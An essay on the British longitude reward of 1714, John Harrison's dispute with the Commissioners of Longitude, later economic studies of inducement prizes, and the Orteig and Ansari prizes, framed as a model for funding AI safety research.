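# The Longitude Prize and other inducement prizes as models for funding AI safety research

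## The longitude reward in operation, 1714 to 1828

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way of finding a ship's longitude, its position east or west, at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison eventually built a watch that met the accuracy limit, quarrelled for a decade with the officials who controlled the money, and collected most of it as an old man. The offer is now the usual example of an inducement prize, money promised in advance to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. Dava Sobel's 1995 book *Longitude* made the story widely known, and people who want prizes to fund AI safety research (work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm) also cite it. Prizes are a form of pull funding, in which the funder pays only when someone delivers a result. The officials who ran the longitude scheme also used push funding, in which the money comes before the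 work, as it does with grants and salaries.

### Longitude as a problem of time

A navigator in 1714 could find latitude from the height of the Sun at noon. Longitude is harder to find because the same Sun and stars pass over every place on a parallel each day, only at different times. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so noon comes four minutes later for every degree a ship sails west, as Harrison explained in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767). Anyone who knows both the local time and the current time at the port of departure can convert the difference into longitude.

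Suppose a ship leaves Portsmouth with a clock set to Portsmouth time. Some weeks later, the navigator works out from the Sun that it is noon on board, and the clock reads twenty past three. The difference is 200 minutes, and the Earth turns one degree every 4 minutes, so the ship is 50 degrees west of Portsmouth. If the clock has drifted by two minutes without anyone knowing, the navigator's answer is wrong by half a degree, which is 30 nautical miles at the equator. A voyage to the West Indies took about six weeks. To arrive with no more than two minutes of unknown error, a clock could drift by at most 120 seconds in 42 days, or roughly 2.9 seconds a day.

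A watch known to lose exactly ten seconds every day is as good for navigation as a perfect one, since the navigator can add the loss back. Clockmakers call this steady gain or loss the watch's rate. Only departures from the rate cause navigational errors, so a fair test requires someone to establish the rate before the ship sails.

### The terms of the Act

The immediate push for a reward came from William Whiston and Humphrey Ditton, two mathematicians promoting their own longitude scheme. *The Board of Longitude* (2025), a history of the episode, describes their lobbying as self-interested and traces how national and political interests turned it into an offer open to anyone. Parliament took advice from Isaac Newton, whose text survives as Royal Museums Greenwich's *Copy of Sir Isaac Newton's opinion on methods for determining longitude*. He listed a watch that kept exact time, the eclipses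 of Jupiter's satellites, and the place of the Moon. He added that a watch able to keep exact time at sea "hath not yet been made", as Conway Morris reports.

The principles were already known. In the preamble, transcribed in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 1*, Parliament called the existing methods "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice". It wanted a method that sailors could use, and it graded the reward by accuracy. The sums below come from the extract in the museums' *Longitude Act 3*, and the clock errors come from the arithmetic above.

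| Reward | Greatest error in longitude | Same error in clock time | Daily drift over 42 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 degree | 4 min | 5.7 s |
| £15,000 | 40 minutes of arc | 2 min 40 s | 3.8 s |
| £20,000 | 30 minutes of arc | 2 min | 2.9 s |

*Book spotlight* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Physics, puts the top reward at more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages.

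To win, a method had to take a ship from Great Britain to a West Indian port of the judges' choosing "without losing their Longitude beyond the limits". *Royal Observatory & history of astronomy* quotes the Act as also requiring that the method be "tried and found Practicable and Useful at Sea". The second phrase was ambiguous. Fifty years later, Harrison took it as a description of what a successful voyage would prove, while the judges took it as a further condition for them to weigh.

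Parliament named about two dozen judges, the Commissioners of Longitude, drawn from politics, the navy and the sciences. It also let them advance up to £2,000 for experiments on promising ideas, so the scheme included some push funding from the start. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* that Parliament never meant to set up a standing board. The commissioners did not meet as a group until 1737. People made many proposals in the meantime, mostly of kinds already under discussion before 1714.

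### Harrison's four timekeepers

Harrison was a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. By the mid-1720s he was designing longcase clocks that kept time to within a second a month, and he thought he could build a portable clock accurate to within three seconds a day. Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal and one of the commissioners, received him kindly in London but felt unable to judge the work. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, Halley sent him to the clockmaker George Graham. MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem* adds that Halley advised him to look for money elsewhere before going to the commissioners, and that Harrison did so.

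Harrison brought his first sea clock, now called H1, to London in 1735. It had two linked balances that swung in opposition, so that the rolling of a ship did not disturb them. In May 1736 the navy took Harrison and the clock to Lisbon. On the way home he correctly told the officers that a headland they took for Start Point was the Lizard, which meant that they were 60 miles off course. The outward leg had gone much worse, and papers described in History Today's *Longitude* suggest that the clock's error on reaching Lisbon was far larger than the Act allowed. The voyage also fell short of the Act's terms because they required a trial to the West Indies. Eight commissioners met on 30 June 1737 and agreed to pay Harrison £500, half of it at once, to build a better clock.

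Harrison finished H2 within two years but then found a basic flaw in it, so it never went to sea. He worked on H3 for nineteen years from 1740, and it never kept time as well as he wanted. The commissioners kept paying him, and experts supported his approach. According to a note of January 1742 on the copy of Newton's advice, twelve men, including Halley, Graham and the astronomer James Bradley, agreed that a watch would be the best method.

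Harrison's breakthrough came with a different sort of machine, a watch. Around 1751 he ordered one with a new type of balance from the watchmaker John Jefferys. Nobody then thought of watches as precision instruments, but it ran surprisingly well. He used the same idea in H4, completed in 1759, which looks like a large pocket watch and ticks five times a second. Its big, fast balance swings through a wider arc than an ordinary watch's. H4 was the first successful marine chronometer, a timekeeper accurate enough to carry the time of a known place at sea.

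### The Jamaica trial

Harrison's son William left Portsmouth with H4 on 18 November 1761 and reached Port Royal, Jamaica, on 19 January 1762. On the way he used the watch to predict an early landfall at Madeira, and the captain was impressed enough to ask to buy the next one made. Popular accounts usually give H4's error at Jamaica as 5.1 seconds, against a limit of 120 seconds.

The figure of 5.1 seconds for H4's error is much weaker than it looks, as a reconstruction in the magazine Ocean Navigator shows. It comes from an anonymous tract that Harrison's supporter James Short almost certainly wrote. Uncorrected, the watch was more than three minutes slow, which is over 45 minutes of arc and too much even for the £15,000 tier. Short reached 5.1 seconds by correcting for the watch's daily loss. It had lost 24 seconds in nine days at Portsmouth, or about 2.66 a day, which comes to some 215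 seconds over 81 days. But the Harrisons had not declared any rate to the officials beforehand, and the number was made public only after the voyage. There was also no agreed longitude for Port Royal to check the watch against. Short's value was out by nine seconds of time, and correcting it would move the error to 14.1 seconds even with his rate. H4 may well have performed superbly, but the trial could not establish that, and Jonathan Betts, a curator of horology at Greenwich, has called it "next to useless".

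Harrison objected that the commissioners had appointed three men to do the computations and would not let him name anyone to check them. They declared that the watch had missed the limits, then refused him a copy of the working. Harrison wrote that when the House of Commons obtained the papers three years later, two of the three computations turned out to prove nothing and the third favoured him.

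### A rival in the Moon

By then the watch had a competitor in the lunar-distance method, which tells time by the Moon's position against the stars. The Moon moves against the stars by about 13 degrees a day, or a little over half a degree an hour, so its angular distance from the Sun or a given star keeps changing. Astronomers can calculate those distances in advance and print them in a table against Greenwich time. At sea the navigator measures the distance and the height of both bodies above the horizon, then corrects for the bending of light in the air and for viewing the Moon from the Earth's surface instead of its centre. The navigator looks up the corrected distance in the table to find Greenwich time, and compares that with local time to get the longitude.

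The Moon takes about two minutes to move one minute of arc, so an error of one minute of arc in the measured distance produces an error of half a degree of longitude, the most allowed for the £20,000 reward. The German astronomer Tobias Mayer had computed lunar tables accurate enough to make the method worth trying, and Nevil Maskelyne, a clergyman and astronomer, became its chief promoter in Britain.

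Harrison accepted the theory of the lunar-distance method but argued that it was hard to use in practice. He said that the Moon is too close to the Sun to observe for about six days a month, and that for another thirteen the navigator has to use a star, which requires a clear horizon at night and a good watch to carry the local time forward. For the remaining eleven days, he doubted that even expert observers on land could agree to within a minute of arc. He cited the French astronomer Lacaille, who had written in 1755 that no one should expect an error below two degrees. Harrison had a large stake in the answer and his evidence was partly out of date, but his point about the unusable days holds.

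### Barbados and the new conditions

The commissioners arranged a second trial of both methods, along with a chair for observing Jupiter's satellites from a moving deck. Maskelyne sailed to Barbados in September 1763 to fix the island's longitude from Jupiter's satellites. William Harrison followed with H4 in March 1764. This time Harrison had worked out a scale of temperature corrections beforehand. The watch arrived with an error of 39.2 seconds, or 9.8 minutes of arc, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude found*; the Naval Historical Society of Australia gives 38.4 seconds. By either figure, H4 was about three times as accurate as the top reward required. The commissioners accepted the result when they met in February 1765.

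The Commissioners of Longitude did not pay Harrison the £20,000. On their advice, Parliament passed a new Act in May 1765 that split the reward. Harrison would get £10,000, less advances, once he had explained the watch on oath and handed over all four timekeepers. He would get the second £10,000, again with deductions, once it was clear that other makers could produce watches as good.

Viscount Barrington, a commissioner as Treasurer of the Navy, made the commissioners' case to a sceptical House of Commons. His notes, described in Cambridge Digital Library's *The Barrington Papers*, show that the commissioners did not doubt the Barbados trial but wanted to know how the watch worked and whether anyone could reproduce it. The public needed a "practicable and useful solution", and one excellent watch by an ageing craftsman might not be that. If Harrison died without disclosing his methods,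 the navy would have paid £20,000 for a single instrument.

Harrison thought this a plain breach of contract. He held that the Act gave the commissioners discretion over only the smaller sums, that the only final test for the main reward was the voyage, and that he had passed it. He argued that Parliament would have had no reason to specify a trial if the commissioners had a general power to add conditions. He said he had foreseen this danger and, before the Barbados voyage, had asked for a written assurance that success would bring the reward "without further Trouble". He said that Lord Sandwich, who was presiding, had told William this would be tautology. By Harrison's account, he first heard of the wider power after the watch had succeeded, when he had already spent nearly forty years on the work. He wanted a court to decide the point, but the new Act prevented that.

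Much depended on the meaning of "practicable". Harrison argued that there were only three grounds for denying that his invention was practicable: that no timekeeper, however good, could be used to find longitude, that others could not copy his, or that it cost too much. On the first, the commissioners had been paying him to build a timekeeper since 1737. On the second, the watchmaker Thomas Mudge, who had attended the disclosure, told the Commons that he could make such watches as well as Harrison could. On cost, Harrison could offer only his opinion that within a few years workmen dividing the labour could sell them for about £100 each, and perhaps for £70 or £80. His case on copying and cost therefore rested on forecasts, which the commissioners were unwilling to pay for.

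### From disclosure to the last payment

Harrison took H4 apart before Maskelyne and six other witnesses in August 1765 and received the rest of the first £10,000 that October. He complained that one of the witnesses, William Ludlam, published an account in the newspapers within six weeks, though the commissioners had promised secrecy so that Harrison could still seek foreign rewards. The commissioners later printed Harrison's drawings too. They kept the watch, hired another witness, Larcum Kendall, to copy it, and refused Harrison's requests to borrow it as a model for his workmen. Harrison wrote that they took seven months to decide how many more watches he had to make, and another eleven to propose testing them for ten months with Maskelyne at Greenwich and two months on a ship anchored in the Downs, off the Kent coast.

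Maskelyne had become Astronomer Royal, and therefore a commissioner. He tested H4 at Greenwich from May 1766 to March 1767, and the commissioners published his report, *An account of the going of Mr. John Harrison's watch*. He concluded that the watch could not be relied on to keep longitude within a degree over a six-week voyage, though it was useful in combination with lunar distances. Harrison replied that Maskelyne had ignored the rate at which the watch gained time. It had been gaining about 17 seconds a day, which adds up to nearly 12 minutes, or three degrees of longitude, in six weeks, and a navigator who knew the rate would have subtracted it. Harrison's objection is right for Maskelyne's first six-week period, but it does not answer the report's evidence that the rate changed in hot weather and again in frost. Harrison blamed the heat on direct sunlight through a window, and he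 conceded that he had never tested the watch down to freezing.

He also accused Maskelyne of having a financial interest in the lunar tables and sole control of the clock used for comparison. He added that a crooked nail could open the locks on the watch's box. Barrington's papers include a note that commissioners could not win the reward, which weakens the financial charge. Maskelyne still appeared to have a conflict of interest, because he was the leading advocate of one method and was judging the other.

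Harrison and his son completed one more watch, then bypassed the commissioners and appealed to George III. In 1773, when Harrison was 80, Parliament voted him £8,750.

Accounts usually say that Harrison received £23,065 in total, but the instalments commonly quoted with that figure add up to only £21,365. The table therefore lists individually only the payments with a firm date or purpose and shows the rest as a balance. The entries for 1741 and 1746 come from a naval account held by Royal Museums Greenwich.

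| Date | Paid to Harrison | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 1737 | £250 | First half of £500 agreed for an improved sea clock |
| March 1741 | £500 | Work on the timekeepers |
| July 1746 | £500 | Work on the timekeepers |
| Various, to 1765 | £3,065 | Balance of the usual total: other building and trial costs |
| 1762 and 1764 | £2,500 | Advances on the reward |
| October 1765 | £7,500 | Remainder of the first £10,000, after disclosure |
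| 1773 | £8,750 | Vote of Parliament |
| **Total** | **£23,065** | |

The balance is uncertain. Royal Museums Greenwich's *List of monies paid to John Harrison*, a note of 1762, records £6,550 in payments by then. This is hard to reconcile with the later total, which leaves only £265 for payments between that note and the payment of October 1765. If the total is right, Harrison received about £4,300 as support for building and testing, and £18,750 as reward. He lived on the support for a quarter of a century before receiving any of the reward.

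### What the Board did next

The quarrel also changed how the commissioners worked. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Board formed only in these years, when the commissioners began to meet regularly and took on a secretary to organize their papers, largely so that they could defend their decisions about money.

The 1765 Act also rewarded work on the lunar-distance method, providing £3,000 to Mayer's widow for his tables and £300 to the mathematician Leonhard Euler, whose work had helped Mayer. It also authorised the Board to publish the *Nautical Almanac*, which Maskelyne launched with the volume for 1767. The *Almanac* printed the Moon's predicted distances for the year ahead, so the heaviest part of the calculation was done once, on land, for all navigators. This was the practical way to find longitude for those who could not afford a chronometer.

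In 1774 Parliament halved the rewards for any new method, to a maximum of £10,000, and widened the Board's remit to other instruments and schemes. The Board paid Kendall £500 for his copy of H4. It paid the instrument maker Jesse Ramsden £615 for his engine for dividing the scales of sextants, on condition that he share the design with other makers. For improved chronometers, it paid Mudge £500 in advance and later a further £3,000, and Thomas Earnshaw £3,000. Day to day, though, the Board spent most of its money on other work. The secretary's accounts for 1769 to 1782, summarised in Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers on payments for Board work*, record spending on repairing instruments, covering the expenses of astronomers on expeditions and publishing the *Almanac*.

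The *Almanac* declined after Maskelyne's death in 1811. Hansard's *Longitude Discovery Bill* records that John Wilson Croker, Secretary to the Admiralty, told the Commons in 1818 that the current volume had eighteen grave errors and the next at least forty. Croker also wanted the Board to reset the accuracy limits from time to time as science advanced, so that the reward would act as "a perpetual spring to human industry". The Act that followed also made the Board responsible for Arctic exploration rewards, and in 1820 the crews of HMS *Hecla* and HMS *Griper* earned £5,000 for progress towards a north-west passage. Parliament dissolved the Board in 1828 and divided its duties between the Admiralty and the Royal Society.

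The historian Derek Howse estimated that the Board spent about £157,000 over its lifetime, according to Cambridge Digital Library's *Accounts of the Board of Longitude*. About a third of that, £53,000, went on rewards. Publications cost £45,000 and brought in £26,000. Expeditions and experiments cost £23,000, and the remaining £36,000 paid for staff and overheads, mainly in the Board's last 25 years.

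## How historians and economists now judge the longitude reward

### The lone genius and his critics

The subtitle of Dava Sobel's *Longitude* calls it the true story of a lone genius. In her telling, Harrison solves a problem that had beaten the learned men of Europe, who then keep him from his money, with Nevil Maskelyne as the villain. Code7700's *Longitude book review* quotes her as writing that the commissioners "changed the contest rules whenever they saw fit" to favour astronomers over "mechanics" like Harrison. According to Royal Museums Greenwich (2025), this story turned the rewards of 1714 into a model for government schemes to encourage innovation.

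Historians who have worked through the commissioners' papers, including Alexi Baker, Richard Dunn, Rebekah Higgitt, Simon Schaffer and Sophie Waring, who wrote *The Board of Longitude*, reject much of this account. The commissioners did not meet as a group until 1737, so for the first 23 years there was no institution that could have obstructed anyone. Individual commissioners, above all the Astronomer Royal, judged proposals separately, much as they had before the Act, according to Cambridge Digital Library's *Confirmed minutes of the Board of Longitude, 1737-1779*. *The Early Commissioners in Transition* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes small, sporadic meetings over the next two decades, mainly to agree funding for Harrison and William Whiston, and cordial relations with Harrison throughout.

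Harrison did not work alone. Schaffer (2014), in *Chronometers, charts, charisma*, reports that when the curator Jonathan Betts repaired H1 in 2008 and 2009, the brasswork, the marks on the dials and the watch chain showed that other skilled workers had made parts of it. George Graham gave Harrison money as well as advice. Higgitt (2017), in *Challenging Tropes*, adds that others had built marine timekeepers before Harrison, and that later makers had to develop his ideas much further before the timekeepers were cheap enough for ordinary ships.

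Navigators used both the clock and the Moon to find longitude, so Sobel's account of a race between the two is also misleading. Schaffer explains that on James Cook's voyages they relied on dead reckoning for a few days at a time, estimating position from speed, heading and time elapsed. Every few weeks they took a fix with the watch, and they occasionally used lunar distances to reset it. A watch that has stopped or drifted is useless until someone finds the reference time another way, so the lunar method made the watch more valuable.

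### What remains of Harrison's grievance

Harrison still had grounds for complaint. Before Parliament added the conditions of 1765, the commissioners had agreed that H4 kept time "with sufficient correctness", in words quoted in the Captain Cook Society's *Solving the problem of longitude*. Sobel's charge that the officials changed the rules is therefore fair for 1765, though it describes the previous three decades poorly.

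Her account of their motives is weaker. The historian Anton Howes defends Maskelyne in *Why innovation prizes fail* (Works in Progress, 2022). Maskelyne had tried the lunar-distance method himself on a voyage to St Helena, knew it was cheaper, and wanted more data before he trusted the watch. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, though Falk (2014), in *Ships, Clocks & Stars*, wonders how impartially the commissioners could discuss the lunar method with its main promoter sitting among them.

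Howes also points out that to "discover" the longitude meant to disclose a method as well as to find one, and he thinks Parliament wanted above all to get secrets disclosed. If so, the commissioners could reasonably ask how the watch worked before paying for it. It is much harder to justify the second condition of 1765 this way. That condition made half the reward depend on whether other people could build watches as good, and Harrison could not control how well others used his method.

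### Prize or grant-maker?

Howes thinks modern prize sponsors have misread the episode more seriously than Sobel did. He argues that the main approaches to longitude were already old in 1714, and that inventors lacked the money to make them work. The offer of £20,000 did little to supply it. By his account, the commissioners individually rejected more than a hundred poor proposals over the next 23 years before they had a reason to meet. Progress came when they began to fund experiments from their much smaller budget, and Harrison received the first grant. Howes compares the mature Board to DARPA, the American defence research agency, and concludes that prizes are better for refining known methods than for finding new ones.

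The 23 years run to the commissioners' first meeting, so they overstate how long the winning line of work took to begin. Harrison started building H1 around 1730, about 16 years after the Act. Baker and colleagues also find that the Act fostered considerable activity and discussion in its first two decades. Howes could reply that this activity did not amount to progress and that most of the schemes were bad, but the evidence for those years is thin. Some of the best records of what the commissioners did and thought come from books by Jane Squire, who had her own longitude scheme. Baker and colleagues warn against dismissing schemes merely because they look odd now, or because their proposers wanted money or had religious motives.

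Howes's argument about the grants is stronger. Harrison probably could not have continued from H2 to H4 without his payments for building and testing, which came to about £180 a year between 1737 and 1761. But no grant from the commissioners paid for H1, the machine that persuaded them to give him one. The grants also cannot be cleanly separated from the prize, because the commissioners were paying a man they hoped would meet the terms of the Act, and he was accepting modest sums while a much larger reward remained on offer.

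The comparison with a research agency fits the later Board best. *The Death and Rebirth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes the Board's support for better optical glass and for an observatory at the Cape of Good Hope. This support came in the Board's last decade, when both longitude methods had already worked for half a century. Howes has good evidence that the Board was useful in funding refinement, testing and publication, but only one good case, Harrison's, of a grant that carried an invention from prototype to success.

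### Did £20,000 draw in Harrison or Mayer?

The motives of Harrison and Tobias Mayer are not well documented. Howes notes that Harrison had apparently been tinkering with clocks for over a decade before he approached the commissioners, and that too little is known of his early life to establish what motivated him. Mayer, whose tables made the lunar method practical, was born nine years after the Longitude Act. He reported his results to the British Admiralty 41 years after the Act, and only after repeated urging from his friends.

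The best evidence that the reward prompted Harrison's or Mayer's work would be a letter or notebook from before the work began that mentions it as a reason for starting. Harrison's later statements are weaker evidence, because by the 1760s he had a strong reason to say he had relied on Parliament's promise. His move from longcase clocks to sea clocks in the late 1720s is also some evidence. The reward was well known by then, and few customers other than the commissioners would have paid for a large experimental sea clock. The money therefore plausibly influenced his choice of problem, even if it had nothing to do with his becoming a clockmaker. Mayer was a mapmaker who could use good lunar tables to fix the longitude of places on land, whatever Britain offered. The reward probably did more to bring his finished work to London than to start it.

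A comparison with countries that offered no reward would be more informative than either biography. Unfortunately the other maritime powers had offered rewards too.

### Khan on failed and withheld rewards

The economic historian Zorina Khan, in *Prestige and Profit* (2017), complains that people base innovation policy on unexamined stories such as that of the longitude reward. Her case relies heavily on the historian David Landes's observation that Spain, Venice and Holland had all offered large sums for longitude, spent heavily on assessing and helping applicants, and eventually given up. That a solution followed Britain's offer does not show that the offer caused it. She adds that a solver could expect large profits anyway, so someone might have built a sea clock without any state reward.

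The earlier failures show that a large reward is not enough by itself, without showing that it is useless. Clockmaking and astronomy were both much better in 1750 than in 1600, and a reward may work only when the necessary knowledge and skills are nearly in place. Howes holds a similar view.

Khan also argues that a withheld prize harms later ones. If a funder refuses to pay someone who has met the conditions, other inventors will expect the same treatment. Suppose an inventor thinks she has a one in ten chance of meeting the terms of a £20,000 offer. If she is sure of being paid, the offer is worth £2,000 to her before costs. If she thinks the judges will find a reason not to pay half the time, it is worth £1,000, and a project that costs £1,500 is no longer worth starting.

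Her Harrison example contains a mistake. The commissioners began paying him in 1737, as Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* records, but she writes that he waited 47 years for compensation and then received it from a source other than the Board. The 47-year figure seems to fit only the interval from about 1726, when he was starting to think about a portable clock, to Parliament's vote of 1773. Nobody formally won the £20,000, but Harrison received most of that sum, so it is also misleading to say that the reward was never paid out.

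Her argument about trust survives the correction, because it needs only the change of terms in 1765. It is less clear whether that change deterred anyone. Even under the less generous Act of 1774, the watchmakers Thomas Mudge, John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw all brought timekeepers to the Board. *Time Trials* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) recounts the disputes that followed, some of which reached Parliament. Good makers clearly still came forward, but by then they could also sell chronometers to shipowners, and no archive lists the people who stayed away.

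### The chronometer makers as a dataset

M. Diane Burton and Tom Nicholas tried to look beyond Harrison's case by assembling data on the inventors of marine chronometers and their patents. Claimants under the Longitude Act could also patent their inventions, so prizes and patents operated as incentives at the same time. In a 2015 draft of *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude*, Nicholas reported that the timing of the Board's progress payments had no systematic influence on entry or patents. Inventors patented often, and more so after the Board no longer existed.

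The published version, *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017), has a different emphasis. It argues that the prize spurred entry by key inventors, that progress payments made it easier to invest in research, and that patents promoted disclosure. These claims can all be true together. A payment to one maker might keep him at work without tempting a rival to begin, and a standing offer might attract a few important people without producing a statistically detectable surge. But the result about timing is the more direct test, and it does not support the idea that visible payments bring in new inventors. The claim about key inventors is harder to check because the offer stood from 1714 to 1828, so the data contain no chronometer makers from those years who worked without it.

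The rise in patents after 1828 suggests that the market had become the main incentive for refinement. The finding on disclosure is also relevant to Harrison's quarrel with the commissioners. A patentee has to describe his invention to get protection, but the commissioners had to get a new Act passed before they could make Harrison explain his.

### Prizes in Britain, France and the United States

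Khan's larger contribution is her study of many ordinary prizes, since one famous prize cannot show how prizes usually perform. In *Prestige and Profit* she matched several thousand awards by the Society of Arts in London, founded in 1754, to patent records and biographies of the applicants. Each year the Society published a list of things it wanted someone to invent or do. Between 1754 and 1782 it proposed 5,932 premiums and paid about a third of them. In 1763 it offered more than £18,000 in cash, and the following year it paid out £2,200.

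The Society refused to reward patented inventions. Khan finds that inventors with something valuable to sell therefore took out patents and ignored the prizes, which left the Society with minor inventions. Economists call this adverse selection. Henry Trueman Wood, one of the Society's secretaries, later called its efforts "quite futile", and the Society turned to lobbying for better patent laws.

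Howes thinks the same rule was sensible because the Society had limited money and did not want to spend it on inventions that patents would have produced anyway. It rewarded useful things with little commercial value, including a lifeboat and a device for sweeping chimneys without sending children up them. Prizes seem not to have driven industrialisation, which is Khan's question, but Howes asks whether they filled gaps that the market left. By that standard, the adverse selection Khan describes is partly the intended result.

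Her French evidence comes from the Society for the Encouragement of National Industry, founded in 1801, which also published lists of problems and the sums it would pay for solving them. By 1820 it had offered 184,000 francs and awarded 41.6 per cent of that. In the half century to 1851, sugar and sugar beet received 9.3 per cent of its award money and locomotives 1.2 per cent. The judges sometimes considered an applicant's moral character. A separate French prize of 100,000 francs for a cure for cholera attracted many worthless entries and stayed largely unspent into the twentieth century.

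Khan also found that fewer than 40 per cent of a sample of Britain's great inventors received any award. Those with an elite education were twice as likely to receive one, while training or work in science and technology made no significant difference. For the United States, she linked about 20,000 entries from nineteenth-century industrial fairs, in cities including Boston, New York and San Francisco, to patents and census returns. Wealthier exhibitors were more likely to win gold and silver medals. Patents, unlike prizes, were associated with more invention in neighbouring counties.

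Almost all the variation in who won at the fairs remained unexplained, and Khan infers that the judges were close to arbitrary. This inference is too strong, because if her data do not measure how good each invention was, judges who rewarded quality alone would also leave most of the variation unexplained. The fairs are also a poor guide to the longitude reward. Exhibitors brought what they had already made, and judges gave medals for neatness or for overcoming hardship, whereas the Act of 1714 set a numerical limit on error. Her findings are best read as a warning about prizes whose judges have no agreed test.

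### Farm machinery, 1839 to 1939

The Royal Agricultural Society of England did have tests, and its record is much better. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers 15,032 inventions that competed at the Society's annual shows between 1839 and 1939, and the 1,986 awards it made. The Society announced most prizes a year ahead. Its engineers then tried the machines on working farms, using an instrument to measure the force needed to pull the ploughs. In 1878 the trials cost about £2,000 a year.

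The Society might have offered prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly, so a simple comparison of prizes and patents would mislead. Brunt and colleagues therefore concentrated on 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle. Because the cycle didn't depend on which technology was advancing, a rise in patents that matched it probably came from the prizes. They also separately counted patents that owners had paid to renew, as a sign of quality.

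Prizes brought in more competitors and were associated with more patents in the same field, and both effects were larger in the rotation years. Medals had a larger effect than cash. The cash covered on average only about a third of the price of one machine, but a gold medal was excellent advertising. Inventors did not seem to be merely switching from one kind of machine to another. Those who never entered the shows also patented more in the prize fields, which suggests that the whole trade learned from the announcements where improvement was wanted.

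About a fifth of the entries had patents, and the patent applications clustered in the year of the show. Some inventors may have hurried to protect a machine before displaying it, in which case the prize changed the date of the patent without increasing invention. The result for people who did not enter is harder to explain this way. The larger limitation is that reapers and ploughs already existed and had buyers, so the study is most informative about improving known machines.

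The Society once withheld a medal in circumstances unlike Harrison's. In 1877 it offered a gold medal for a machine to bind sheaves, and after a field trial the judges decided that no entry was good enough. They kept the competition open and gave the medal the next year to the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick, who had returned with an improved machine. Khan's worry about trust applies when a funder refuses someone who has met the terms, whereas these competitors had failed a test they knew about in advance.

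### How the chronometer spread

Chronometers took decades to become common after H4. The East India Company had equipped its whole fleet by the mid-1790s, and other shipping followed in the nineteenth century. Arnold and Earnshaw simplified the design and produced chronometers on a larger scale. According to Falk, Britain made more than 2,000 in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, compared with a few hundred in France.

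Miotto and Pascali (2025), in *Solving the longitude puzzle*, estimate what this did to navigation, using more than 287,000 logbook entries from 1750 to 1855. Ships were getting faster for many reasons, so they looked for a pattern that only the chronometer should produce. Lunar distances need a clear view of the sky, and a chronometer needs much less of one. Longitude also matters far more in the open ocean than along a coast, where sailors steer by landmarks. They therefore compared changes in speed between the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as follows:

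Effect = (change in cloudy open sea − change in clear open sea) − (change on cloudy coasts − change on clear coasts)

A better hull would speed up ships in all four settings, so its effect would largely cancel out. The measured effect was positive and came entirely from the open sea. From the 1810s, ships also crossed cloudy parts of the ocean more often. They no longer had to reach the latitude of their destination first and then sail along it. These findings agree with Higgitt's view that the new methods did little for sailors' safety at first but mattered in the long run by making voyages quicker and more predictable and by improving charts.

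The evidence on trade is indirect, because Miotto and Pascali measure voyages and towns, not cargoes. They calculated how much the chronometer shortened the best round trip from Europe to each stretch of coast, then compared these savings with the growth of towns. A one per cent saving in sailing time was associated with an urban population about 1.7 per cent larger in 1850 and 4.7 per cent larger in 1900. Inland areas showed no effect. On a rough calculation, the chronometer accounts for about a fifth of the growth in urban population outside Europe in the nineteenth century. Part of this effect seems to have come through British colonial expansion.

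These are very large effects, and Miotto and Pascali call the calculation crude. One of their two sources on town populations has useful figures only every fifty years, and the other fills many gaps with assumptions. By 1900 steamships carried much of the world's traffic, so the larger effect in that year must reflect early growth that compounded, or something else that favoured the same coasts. Even if the estimates are right, they measure the value of the chronometer, not of the reward. If another maker would have produced a workable sea watch twenty years after Harrison, the reward was responsible for at most the gains from those twenty years, when most ships did not yet carry a chronometer.

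## Prizes and purchase commitments from the Orteig Prize to 2026

### The Orteig Prize, 1919 to 1927

Records of twentieth-century prizes often name the losers as well as the winner and sometimes give what they spent, which makes it easier to see what prize money attracts. In 1919 the New York hotelier Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris. Nobody tried until 1926, and the innovation agency Nesta attributes the delay to the danger. Aero engines also became much more reliable in those seven years, which fits Khan's and Howes's view that a reward works best when the necessary skills are nearly in place.

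The French war pilot René Fonck made the first serious attempt, in an aircraft Igor Sikorsky had built for it. Sikorsky put in $100,000, four times the purse, according to Akarinohon's *Orteig Prize*. The overloaded aircraft crashed on take-off, killing two of the four men aboard. *The Orteig Prize* (Brady, 2002) lists the other rivals, who included the polar flyer Richard Byrd, the navy pilots Noel Davis and Stanton Wooster, and the Frenchmen Charles Nungesser and François Coli. Davis and Wooster died in a test flight, and Nungesser and Coli disappeared over the Atlantic. Charles Lindbergh, a little-known airmail pilot, won in May 1927 by flying alone to Paris. By then, six men had died in three crashes and a fourth crash had injured three more, according to Kiwix's *Orteig Prize*.

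Peter Diamandis, who founded the prize organisation XPRIZE, credits Orteig with transforming aviation. He and Steven Kotler wrote, in a passage quoted in HeroX's *History of Challenges the Orteig Prize*, that the number of paying American air passengers grew thirtyfold in 18 months. Both Diamandis and HeroX, which runs prize competitions, have an interest in crediting the prize. Lindbergh made flying popular, but Congress had opened airmail to private contractors in 1925 and provided for the licensing of pilots and aircraft in 1926, so aviation was likely to grow anyway. The crossing also stayed dangerous, and Century of Flight describes further deaths over the Atlantic that summer.

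### The Ansari XPRIZE and the arithmetic of entry

Diamandis modelled his prize on Orteig's. In 1996 he announced $10 million for a privately financed spacecraft that could carry a pilot and the weight of two passengers to 100 kilometres, twice within two weeks. Mojave Aerospace Ventures won on 4 October 2004 with SpaceShipOne, which Burt Rutan designed and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for. The terms left little room for dispute. The Space Review reported that the chief judge went through altitude, schedule and reusability one by one and declared the prize won.

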